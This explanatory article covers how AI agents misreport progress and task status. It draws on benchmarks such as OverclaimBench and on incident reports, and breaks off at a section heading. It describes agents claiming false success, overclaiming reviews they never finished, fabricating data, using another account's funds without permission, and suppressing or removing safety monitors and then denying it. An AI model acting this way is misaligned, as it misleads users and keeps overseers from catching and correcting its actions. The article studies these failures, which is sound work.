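# Communication failures in AI agents: progress, uncertainty and task status

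## What counts as a communication failure in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read files, search databases, open web pages or send payments. People give agents work that takes minutes or hours, and afterwards they learn what happened mostly from the messages the agent writes. A communication failure occurs when those messages leave the user with a wrong belief, or no usable belief, about how far the work got, how certain the result is, or whether the task is finished.

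*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. In one example, an airline's customer-service agent tells a passenger that it has updated the reservation and returned $686 to the passenger's card, but the airline's database holds no such refund. Nothing crashed, and the agent neither refused nor passed the passenger to a human, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

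### What happens in a run, and what the user sees of it

A run starts with an instruction, such as "refund my ticket". The software around the model, called the harness, puts that instruction into the model's input along with a list of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to look up the booking. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the input, and the model writes its next step from the updated input. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user, which is the final report. An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job, and it then depends on their reports much as the user depends on the final report.

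Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result, while the outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

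The user normally sees little of this beyond the final report. A passenger in a chat window has no access to the tool calls. A programmer could often scroll back through them, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely follow each action. They hand over the task, come back to a report, and use it to decide what to review or accept. When the work spans several sessions, the next agent also starts from the account the previous one left. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the run as a black box to the user, who can judge it only by the final report. That is a simplification, since a user can open the program and find it still broken, and many do, but it describes fairly well the user's position when deciding whether to check the work.

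### The kinds of failure

The refund case is a failure about status, the kind that most of the research covers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, sorted the breakdowns they found in 20,574 real coding sessions into seven kinds. One of these, "inaccurate self-reporting", covers agents that misreport the status of their own work. Yang and colleagues examined that category more closely, classifying 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or corrected. In 235 of them the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared code repository and reported "Done." The user had wanted it to update a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes), but the pull request tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository, so the push did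 not update it.

Other claims in the collection get a fact about the work wrong. One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the directory held 10. Another said that its fix was "already on" a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Yang and colleagues also call a claim "unfaithful" if it goes beyond what the records support, even if no one can show that it is false. Their example is an agent that announced "All clean" based on a code checker's summary line, which showed only that the check had run.

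A report can also mislead by what it leaves out. In one of Guo and colleagues' set-ups, the user asks a question about a slide file, but the experimenters have disabled the tool that reads slides and put a text file with a similar name and plausible contents in the same folder. An agent that answers from the text file without saying so may have written nothing false, but the user now believes that the answer comes from the slides. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a report can mislead, using terms they developed for OverclaimBench, their test of agents that review sets of files. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did work which its own transcript shows it did not do. An omission fails to disclose the gap but makes no explicit false claim.

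An agent can also leave out doubt when it reports its findings. In another of the cases from Yang and colleagues, an agent was trying to find out why an application played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one audio stream might not be receiving anything. In its final report, the agent dropped the "might" and asserted that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", although none of its observations had isolated that component as the cause. When an agent puts a number on its confidence, that number is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent turns out to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines the quantity being estimated as the probability that an agent built on the same model will succeed at the whole task, given the information at hand. This is closer to "can I fix this bug through a series of edits and test runs?" than to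 "do I know the capital of France?"

An agent can also fail by not asking the user a question it should have asked. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing details, one run of a bank-transactions task ended with the agent asking which company to look for and where to write the output. Had it picked a company itself and reported success, the user would not have known that the result rested on a guess. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them. But the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of this problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of varied users, 53% of the 609 questions that agents asked concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned one the user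 had left out.

Finally, an accurate message can still be useless. Suppose an agent finishes a four-hour job with a sixty-paragraph report on every file it edited, and mentions a failed database update only in paragraph forty-one. A user who reads only the beginning and end will believe the update succeeded, and one who stops halfway won't know whether it did. Comparing the report with the transcript won't reveal the problem, because the two agree.

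### A formal definition

For failures about status there is a compact definition, from Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, who needed one in order to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Let $x$ be the user's instruction, $\tau$ the transcript and $R$ the final report. Two judgments, each worth 0 or 1, go into the definition:

- $\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau)$ is 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the instruction as required, and 0 otherwise.
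- $\phi_{\text{report}}(x,R)$ is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed it, and 0 otherwise.

The report is unfaithful when

$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x,R),$$

that is, when the completion it claims exceeds the completion that the transcript supports. Since both values are 0 or 1, this happens in exactly one situation: the transcript does not support completion and the report claims it anyway.

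In the refund example, $\phi_{\text{exec}}=0$ if the transcript contains no successful refund call. The agent told the passenger that the money was on its way to the card, so $\phi_{\text{report}}=1$ and the report is unfaithful. If the agent had written that it could not process the refund and was transferring the passenger to a colleague, both values would be 0 and the report would be faithful, even though the passenger would still have no money. Advani calls this an honest failure. Faithfulness here describes the agent's account of what it did, so an agent can report faithfully even if it fails at every task.

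In the slides example, the agent that answers from the text file without saying so scores 0 on execution, because the user asked for an answer from the slides, and 1 on the report. Suppose instead that it writes: "I could not open the slides. This answer comes from a text file in the same folder, which may differ." The answer is the same, but the agent no longer claims to have done what the user asked, so both values are 0 and the report is faithful. Xu and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to fall back on web search, outside knowledge or even a hypothetical reconstruction, provided that the report clearly discloses it. Guo and colleagues, from whom they took the formula, are more lenient and count an agent as honest if an invented file merely contains hints that it is synthetic. That seems generous, since a user who doesn't open the file won't see the hints.

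The definition has limits, some of which affect how to interpret the numbers in this field. Xu and colleagues exclude cases where the agent finishes the job but doesn't say so, although the user may well redo the work as a result. Because the definition records only whether the agent finished and whether it said it did, it also can't capture errors inside a broadly correct account. The agent that miscounted the to-do items created the files it intended to and said so, so both values are 1, yet Yang and colleagues count its report as unfaithful. The missing "might" in the audio case and the sixty-paragraph report are just as hard to express in these terms.

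Whether a report counts as a failure also depends on what a checker compares it with. Xu and colleagues use the transcript, while a false success depends on the state of the system. The two usually agree, as they do for the refund, but not always. If the refund tool returns "OK" and the payment fails a minute later, a report that the refund is complete is faithful to the transcript but is still a false success. If an agent reads forty of fifty files, says it read all fifty, and happens to find every defect, the result is fine but the report is an overclaim. Two studies can therefore find quite different failure rates in the same set of runs without either being wrong.

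### Hallucination, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and scheming

Language models produce false or misleading statements in several other well-studied ways. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from these by asking what a statement is about, what one checks it against, and what triggers it. Comparing the airline agent's case with each of them helps show the differences.

If the agent tells the passenger that the fare includes a second suitcase when it doesn't, that is a factual hallucination, a false statement about the world that has to be checked against the fare rules. The refund claim is about the agent's own actions, and the evidence against it is already in the agent's input, among the tool results. The distinction is not sharp, and in practice the difference is where one has to look for the evidence. Advani is willing to call false success a form of hallucination about task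 completion, but notes that it arises in response to tool outputs and the state of the system.

Sycophancy means echoing a view that the user has expressed. For example, an agent is sycophantic if it agrees that the airline caused a delay just because the passenger insists it did. One can test for this by checking whether the agent's answer changes with the passenger's opinion. A passenger who asks for a refund has expressed no opinion on whether the refund went through, so the agent has no view to echo.

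In unfaithful reasoning, the explanation a model writes on its way to an answer misstates why it gave that answer. For example, the agent might turn down an upgrade because of a stray hint in its input, but write a paragraph about fare classes. The transcript alone isn't enough to establish whether the explanation is wrong, because the real cause may not appear in the text. An overclaim misstates what the agent did, which a reader can check against the tool calls.

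Scheming is the most alarming of the four. A scheming model pursues a goal that its users do not share and hides this from them. Experiments on scheming typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Smyth and colleagues did neither and put no pressure on the agents to lie, but the agents still gave misleading reports. A scheming agent would presumably file false reports too, so the categories overlap, but a false report that a task is done is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

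### Honest mistake or dishonest report

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise way to ask whether the agent in the refund case lied. It defines an "honesty bug" as a case in which a system that owes its user a faithful report explicitly asserts something that contradicts what it judges to be true as it writes. The transcript and the database are not enough to identify an honesty bug here, because they do not establish what the model judged to be true.

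Xiao and colleagues give the example of an agent told to run a set of software tests and say whether all of them passed. The log shows one failure. Just before reporting, the agent writes in its reasoning text that one test failed and that the suite did not pass. It then reports that all tests passed. If one accepts that the reasoning text reflects the model's judgment, this is an honesty bug. With only the log and the report, the report is still factually wrong, but Xiao and colleagues would judge its honesty "inconclusive".

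The refund message could have come about in either way. Perhaps the refund tool returned an error, the harness dropped that result from the input to save space, and the model carried on as if the call had worked. In that case the model sincerely reported a mistaken judgment, and the harness needs repair. Or perhaps the error was still in the input, and the model acknowledged it in its reasoning text but wrote the cheerful message anyway. The passenger reads the same sentence in both cases. Other cases fall in between. Advani inspected false successes by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that the model argued in its reasoning text that the action should have succeeded, without checking the state of the system, and then claimed success. Taken at face value, the model honestly reported a bad judgment, but nobody would want to rely on a report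 made without checking.

Under this definition, a true statement can be an honesty bug if the model judged it to be false. An agent that bluffs in a game of Werewolf does not commit one, because the rules permit deception. Xiao and colleagues also restrict the term to explicit claims, which excludes omissions, implications and gaps in confidence. The agent that silently swapped the text file for the slides therefore did not commit an honesty bug, even if it knew what it was doing, unless it also said something explicitly false.

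Most studies of agents' reports do not attempt this distinction, mainly because they lack the evidence. Researchers can compare a report with a transcript using only those two documents, but they need the model's original reasoning text to find out what it judged when it wrote the report. Providers of commercial models may supply that text, a summary, or nothing. Even the original text can be a poor guide. Xiao and colleagues cite a case, reported by the AI company Cohere, in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted to upload data to an outside address while its reasoning described replying without any tool calls. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute, because the answer may reflect a judgment it formed later.

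Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their superiors. However, they measure the gap between an agent's report and its transcript, and they say that they do not mean a maliciously learned policy. Xu and colleagues use the same measurement but avoid the word, arguing that nobody can determine intention from a transcript.

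## What harm follows when an agent's report is wrong?

The passenger waiting for a $686 refund is no better off if the agent misreported it in good faith. A wrong report causes harm through what people do, or fail to do, after reading it. A user may act on false information. A supervisor may miss an unauthorized action because the report leaves it out. Researchers may build on results that nobody obtained.

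The harm from a wrong report is separate from the harm of the failure behind it. An accurate message would not have produced the refund, but the passenger would have known to phone the airline that afternoon. Because the message was false, they lose the weeks until they read a card statement, and perhaps whatever they spend in the meantime because they think the money is coming. If the airline accepts refund requests for only thirty days, they could lose the whole sum.

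### Acting on a false state of affairs

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.Ai, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it in writing to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent deleted his database anyway and then, by Lemkin's account in Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident*, hid what it had done and lied about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database and promised a refund. He did not address the alleged lying in his apology, so that claim rests on Lemkin's account. The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but an explanation a model gives afterwards proves little.

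The deletion caused most of the damage in that case, and an accurate report would not have undone it. But Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and an owner only restores a backup after learning that the data is gone. Until then, the owner may keep adding work to a broken system or make decisions based on its empty tables.

Sometimes the user gets no report at all. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to Boston 25 News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about the sale until the stranger was outside his house. He and the buyer eventually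 made amends. Sharing the address was also a mistake, but a one-line message about the pickup would have given Robb the chance to cancel.

More often, the harm is wasted time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected many complaints that users had posted on the social network X, and Common Dreams describes several of them. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, and made up a dataset so that the dashboard would look fixed. xAI's model Grok told a user for months that human reviewers were considering her edits to xAI's online encyclopedia. It gave her ticket numbers and a turnaround time of 48 to 72 hours, but nobody was receiving or reviewing her edits.

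In another case, Google's Gemini used stored information about a user's activity in another service without consent, then claimed to have inferred it. Its reasoning text included the line "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge". A user who believes the claim has no reason to look for the setting that shares the data. Some of these systems were chatbots with no long task to report on, but the harm is of the same kind, because a truthful message would have led the user to act differently.

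### How much a spot check catches

The obvious protection is to check the work. Some invented round numbers show how far that gets.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks. The agent completes 900 and says so. It fails at the other 100, admits to 55 of those failures, and reports the remaining 45 as done. The company now has 55 tasks that it knows need attention and 945 reports of success, and the share of those reports that are false is

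$$\frac{45}{900+45}=\frac{45}{945}\approx 4.8\%.$$

A reviewer picks 5% of the 945 reports at random, which is about 47. The sample should contain about $0.05\times 45=2.25$ of the 45 false reports, so the reviewer finds about two and the other 43 go undetected. There is also roughly a one in ten chance that the reviewer finds none and concludes that the agent is reliable. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false report on sight, which is optimistic.

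Checking every report would find all 45 false ones, but the reviewer would have to read 21 reports for each one found. At ten minutes a report, that is three and a half hours of work per silent failure. That may be worth it for a payment but isn't for a badly named file, so a sensible company would check reports about payments and skip those about file names.

When an agent fails less often, a reviewer finds fewer false reports per hour of checking. Suppose the agent now fails at only 50 tasks in 1,000 but still reports 45% of its failures as successes. That leaves about 22 or 23 false reports, half as many as before, but they are among some 972 reports of success, and the reviewer needs more than seven hours to find one. At some point people reasonably stop looking, and then nobody finds the remaining failures until they cause trouble.

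The errors also add up when one piece of work depends on others. If someone writes a summary that draws on ten of the original 945 "done" tasks, and the failures are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the ten is false is

$$1-\left(\frac{900}{945}\right)^{10}\approx 39\%.$$

Had the agent admitted all 100 failures, the company would have had the same 900 finished tasks and that chance would have been zero.

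### Actions that a supervisor never hears about

A spot check of this kind tests whether the agent did the task, but it won't reveal whether the agent used a method nobody had allowed.

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for cryptocurrency trading. The job included deploying programs on a test network, where developers try out software with tokens that have no market value. The model couldn't get any tokens by the normal means, so it used someone else's account. Its final report left out where the funds came from, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, which draws on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that it did so only in a review of earlier activity.

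The account's owner lost only some network fees, paid in worthless tokens, so the direct harm was close to nil. The delay is more worrying. The deployment had succeeded, and anyone who tested it would have found that it worked. Xu and colleagues' formula compares claimed with actual completion, so the report would probably count as faithful. The model left out the one sentence that would have alerted a supervisor, although its reasoning text shows that it had considered whether using the funds was ethical and decided that they were effectively abandoned. OpenAI objected that the model had substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

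On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two more cases from coding work inside the company. Both involved its misalignment monitor, software that watches for agents acting against people's intentions and alerts the security team. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build some test tasks from feedback in Slack, the workplace chat application, and told it not to post anything there. The agent later told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). This was true, but the agent had also suppressed the monitor's automatic alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings that no human heard about. A researcher reading that message would have concluded that the agent had followed the instruction and done nothing else of note.

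The second case, which OpenAI found on 6 October, involved an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. The agent told the user that it had finished migrating a program, but did not mention that the migrated program no longer had its monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The agent had removed an enabled monitor, and OpenAI describes its answer as a false claim.

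This failure is more serious than the omission in the wallet case. An omission leaves the user free to ask, and a user with some experience of agents will. Here the user asked the right question and came away with a false belief and more confidence in it than before. Simple ignorance is a poor explanation, because OpenAI says that the agents in both October cases had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company admits that it has no satisfying explanation beyond that, and it is investigating whether its models tend to evade this kind of monitoring or just fail to understand why it matters.

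Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that neither case led to a break-in at an outside service. OpenAI rated neither at its highest severity level, and no automatic system stopped either run. But OpenAI did lose some oversight of its own software, and it says it has seen several other cases in which an agent launched a deployment with monitoring turned off. If an agent reports that all is well when monitoring is off, the people responsible will find out late if something goes wrong.

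### Results that nobody obtained

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September 2026) sets out a procedure for disclosing cases like these and was published with six reports. One concerns a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model could not retrieve the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The false attribution does as much damage as the false numbers, because a reader who might have looked up an unsourced figure will probably assume that the agent took it from the named source. The reader may then copy it into a spreadsheet, where nothing distinguishes it from a real figure.

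Another of the six concerns very long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run outgrows that limit, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into these summaries to conceal mistakes from the user, including instructions to invent missing historical data without disclosing it and to hide mismatches between versions of a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 9 July 2026.

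This kind of summary is a report that the agent writes to itself. If it contains an instruction to fill a gap with invented data, the model may have no record of the gap when it writes its final report, and the invented data will look like any other input. These runs took place in training, so they are evidence that invented data can enter a report this way and don't show that any customer relied on it. But some users in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection got such results from products on the market. They complained that the agent had made up metrics for data it had never analysed and claimed to have debugged code it had never fixed.

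Wrong reports can also distort measurements of AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it found more than 100 solutions in its capability evaluations that it judged to be cheating. If its staff had taken those solutions at face value, they would have credited the models with abilities the models had not demonstrated. METR believes there were probably other attempts to cheat that failed.

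A developer might ask an agent to run 200 safety tests on a new model. If the agent runs 120, finds no problem, and reports that the model passed all 200, the developer will decide whether to release the model partly on the basis of 80 tests that never took place. This error would be harder to notice than a missing refund, which a passenger will eventually complain about, because a skipped test prompts no complaint and looks the same in the report as a test that found no problem. The fabricated earnings figures and the cheating in METR's evaluations make the scenario plausible, but the release decision is so far hypothetical.

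### Two collections of incidents, and why neither gives a rate

METR gathered its incidents for a larger project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR has kept adding to the catalogue, which by June contained 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention.

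Each incident gets a score on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both axes have four tiers, defined by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of the task, further up it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic, then places each incident within its tier, based on how hard the overreach would have been for a human or how hard the deception would be to discover reliably. The choice of judge is slightly awkward because seven of the incidents come from that model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a model at release.

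Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it. This is less reassuring now than it was in June, because agents weakened the monitoring in both of the October cases at OpenAI.

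It is tempting to read a rate off these numbers, for instance that agents conceal more than half of their transgressions. The way METR collected the incidents rules that out:

- Eighteen came from its own capability evaluations. METR picked the ones it found most interesting in a quick review, out of the more than 100 cheating solutions mentioned above.
- Twenty-four came from public documents, which METR had a language-model agent search. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post the other three. METR believes that most of these 24 happened during real use.
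- Two came from companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the incidents more realistic but no more representative. Incidents that involve concealment are more interesting, so the selection probably raised the share of deceptive cases. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe such incidents in enough detail to score. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave worse than those of a company that publishes none. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

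With funding from the British government's AI Security Institute, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined exchanges with AI systems that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified nearly 700 incidents of what they call scheming. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, the term covers any case in which a system acted out of line with its user's intentions or took covert or deceptive action, so an incident can qualify without evidence of a hidden goal. The number of credible incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period.

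The incident rate is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks the people who post on X gave their agents in those months. If they gave them 700,000 tasks, 700 incidents would be one in a thousand, but if they gave them 700 million, it would be one in a million. The 4.9-fold rise has the same problem. Agents may have misbehaved more often, but the count could have risen just as much with no change in the agents if five times as many people were using them, or if posting screenshots of agents' lies had become fashionable.

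The sample is also biased because users can only post about false reports they have detected. In the invented example above, they might complain about the two false reports that the reviewer found, but not about the other 43. A collection of complaints is therefore likely to miss the most convincing false reports. It may also include ordinary errors that users mistook for lies, although the researchers tried to select credible cases. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell from the posts which is larger.

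OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own disclosures. It calls them "reports of individual instances" that shouldn't be taken as reflecting how often misalignment occurs (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Measuring that rate requires choosing a set of tasks in advance and counting every report the agents make, good and bad.

### Harms on record and harms that people predict

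The recorded harm to ordinary users is real but mostly modest. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, mentions emails and files that agents deleted without permission. The entry's summary is AI-generated, but the researchers themselves wrote that many of the incidents "resulted in real-world harms", and also that the deception was largely "low-stakes". Both statements can be true, since losing a folder is usually a small harm unless it held the only copy of something. But the first statement covers disobedient actions as well as false reports, and deleting an email would have been harmful even if the agent had admitted it at once. Nobody has measured how much of the total harm the false reports caused.

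The serious harms are mostly predictions. The Centre's researchers argue that today's small deceptions are precursors of strategic ones, which could be catastrophic once agents work in the military or in national infrastructure. METR worries more specifically about what it calls a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any human knowing. Misleading reports matter here because such a deployment can last only while people are unaware of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents AI companies use internally could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, and plausibly had a motive to. It added that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down seemed well beyond the agents' abilities.

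OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) said that deployed models had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm, and that the most common failures were simple ones, such as pretending to have completed a task. OpenAI expected the danger to grow as agents took on more complex work with real consequences. In July 2026 a group of its agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The attack makes it hard to argue that agents lack the means to do significant damage, although it was not itself a reporting failure and does not strictly contradict OpenAI's statement, which was about deployed models.

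An omission in an agent's report can cause harm even if it isn't a precursor to strategic deception. The precursor argument is open to doubt, since an agent can say "done" too early without a hidden goal, and that habit may never lead to deception. But if an agent has access to something valuable and takes an action it shouldn't, a report that leaves the action out is enough to keep people from stopping it, whatever the reason for the omission. In the wallet case, the model cited the tokens' lack of value as a reason for using them, so it might have behaved differently with real money. For the three months before OpenAI noticed, though, only the model's judgment that the tokens were worthless limited the damage.

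## How often do agents misreport the work they have done?

Published rates of misreporting range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things. An agent can only report a false success when it has failed, so the rate depends on how often it fails as well as how it reports those failures. The same agent makes more false reports on hard or impossible tasks than on easy ones. Some researchers divide the number of misleading reports by all runs, while others divide it by failed runs only, which gives a much higher rate from the same data.

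When agents fall short, they often give a misleading report. In each test suite described here, the average rate across models was between a third and four fifths of such runs.

### Long reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench in September 2026. Each of its five scenarios gives the agent a set of files and asks for a one-page brief. The agent audits a billing service's code for security (100 files), reviews the configuration of a company's servers (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vets a collection of mathematical proofs (240), or turns a software team's backlog into a plan (519). Nothing in these scenarios is broken, and even the largest set of files takes up only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. The instructions ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, so an agent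 that skipped files has an obvious place to say so.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involve code. The total was 1,140 runs.

To find out what an agent had read, a program searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent or one of its subagents. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the lists of touched and untouched files and classified the report by whether it disclosed that some files were untouched, left this out, or claimed a complete review.

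Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted this in 152 of those runs, omitted it in 213 and overclaimed in 409. In one clear overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and told the user that it had read all 240 in full. In a run on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it. The judge counted that report as an omission. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in another run on the proofs, saying that it had read 74 of them line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its account.

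The share of misleading reports depends on the denominator:

$$\frac{409+213}{774}\approx 80.4\%\ \text{of incomplete runs},\qquad \frac{409+213}{1140}\approx 54.6\%\ \text{of all runs}.$$

The higher figure is useful to someone who already knows that a review is incomplete and wonders whether the agent will admit it. A user who has just received a report doesn't know whether the review is complete, so for them the chance that the report is misleading is about 55%.

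The table gives the number of runs with each result, out of 100 for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, share of incomplete runs | Misleading, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% | 40% |
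| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% | 75% |

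The ranking of models depends on whether the rate of misleading reports covers all reports or only those where the model skipped files. GPT-5.6-sol almost never admitted a gap, but a smaller share of all its reports misled the user than of Grok-4.6's, because it touched every file more than twice as often. The ranking also depends on which kinds of misreport are counted. Of Grok-4.6's 100 reports, 62 were misleading, because it usually left the gap out. It made only 8 explicit false claims, the fewest of any model, so a test that counted only those would rank it as the most honest of the twelve. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap out, and either admitted it or denied it.

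Small differences in the table mean little because most models have between 50 and 80 incomplete runs, so sampling error alone could move a rate by about ten points either way. Gemini's 85% comes from only two scenarios, both long collections of text that other models also tended to skim.

#### What the agents missed

Before running any agent, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as an alarm for fraud whose response someone had switched off. They could then check whether a false claim of a complete review also hid something that mattered. Counting every planted defect in every run, the agents missed:

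- 32.4% (342 of 1,055) in runs that touched every file
- 42.0% (273 of 650) in runs with an omission
- 58.2% (720 of 1,237) in runs with an overclaim
- 76.8% (367 of 478) in runs that admitted the gap

Overclaiming runs missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file, mostly because the agents had not read the relevant code. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it removes the user's reason to look again.

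The runs with honest admissions did worst at finding defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Scoring agents only by the defects they found would rank the honest runs below the overclaiming ones, even though a user who is told that 113 proofs remain unread knows where to look.

#### How far the OverclaimBench figures carry

The test counts a file as touched even if the agent read only part of it, which lowers the measured overclaim rates. One run by GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and it passed after reporting that it had read all 240. Only 19.3% of runs read every line that the program could check. If "I read the file" means reading the whole file, more of these reports were false than the 409 counted as overclaims.

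The choice of scenarios pushes the rates up. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, with large collections, nested folders and defects that no single keyword search would reveal, partly because real code looks like that and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They are right to warn against generalising the rates to all tasks, because they kept adjusting the tasks until agents misbehaved. They mostly used Claude Opus to test the tasks during design, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Even so, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate in the table.

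Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed complete coverage or merely failed to disclose the gap, which affects the split between overclaims and omissions but not their sum. This check supports the stability of the 80.4% figure more than its accuracy, because the judge could be making the same mistakes each time.

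### Customer-service tasks that ended in failure

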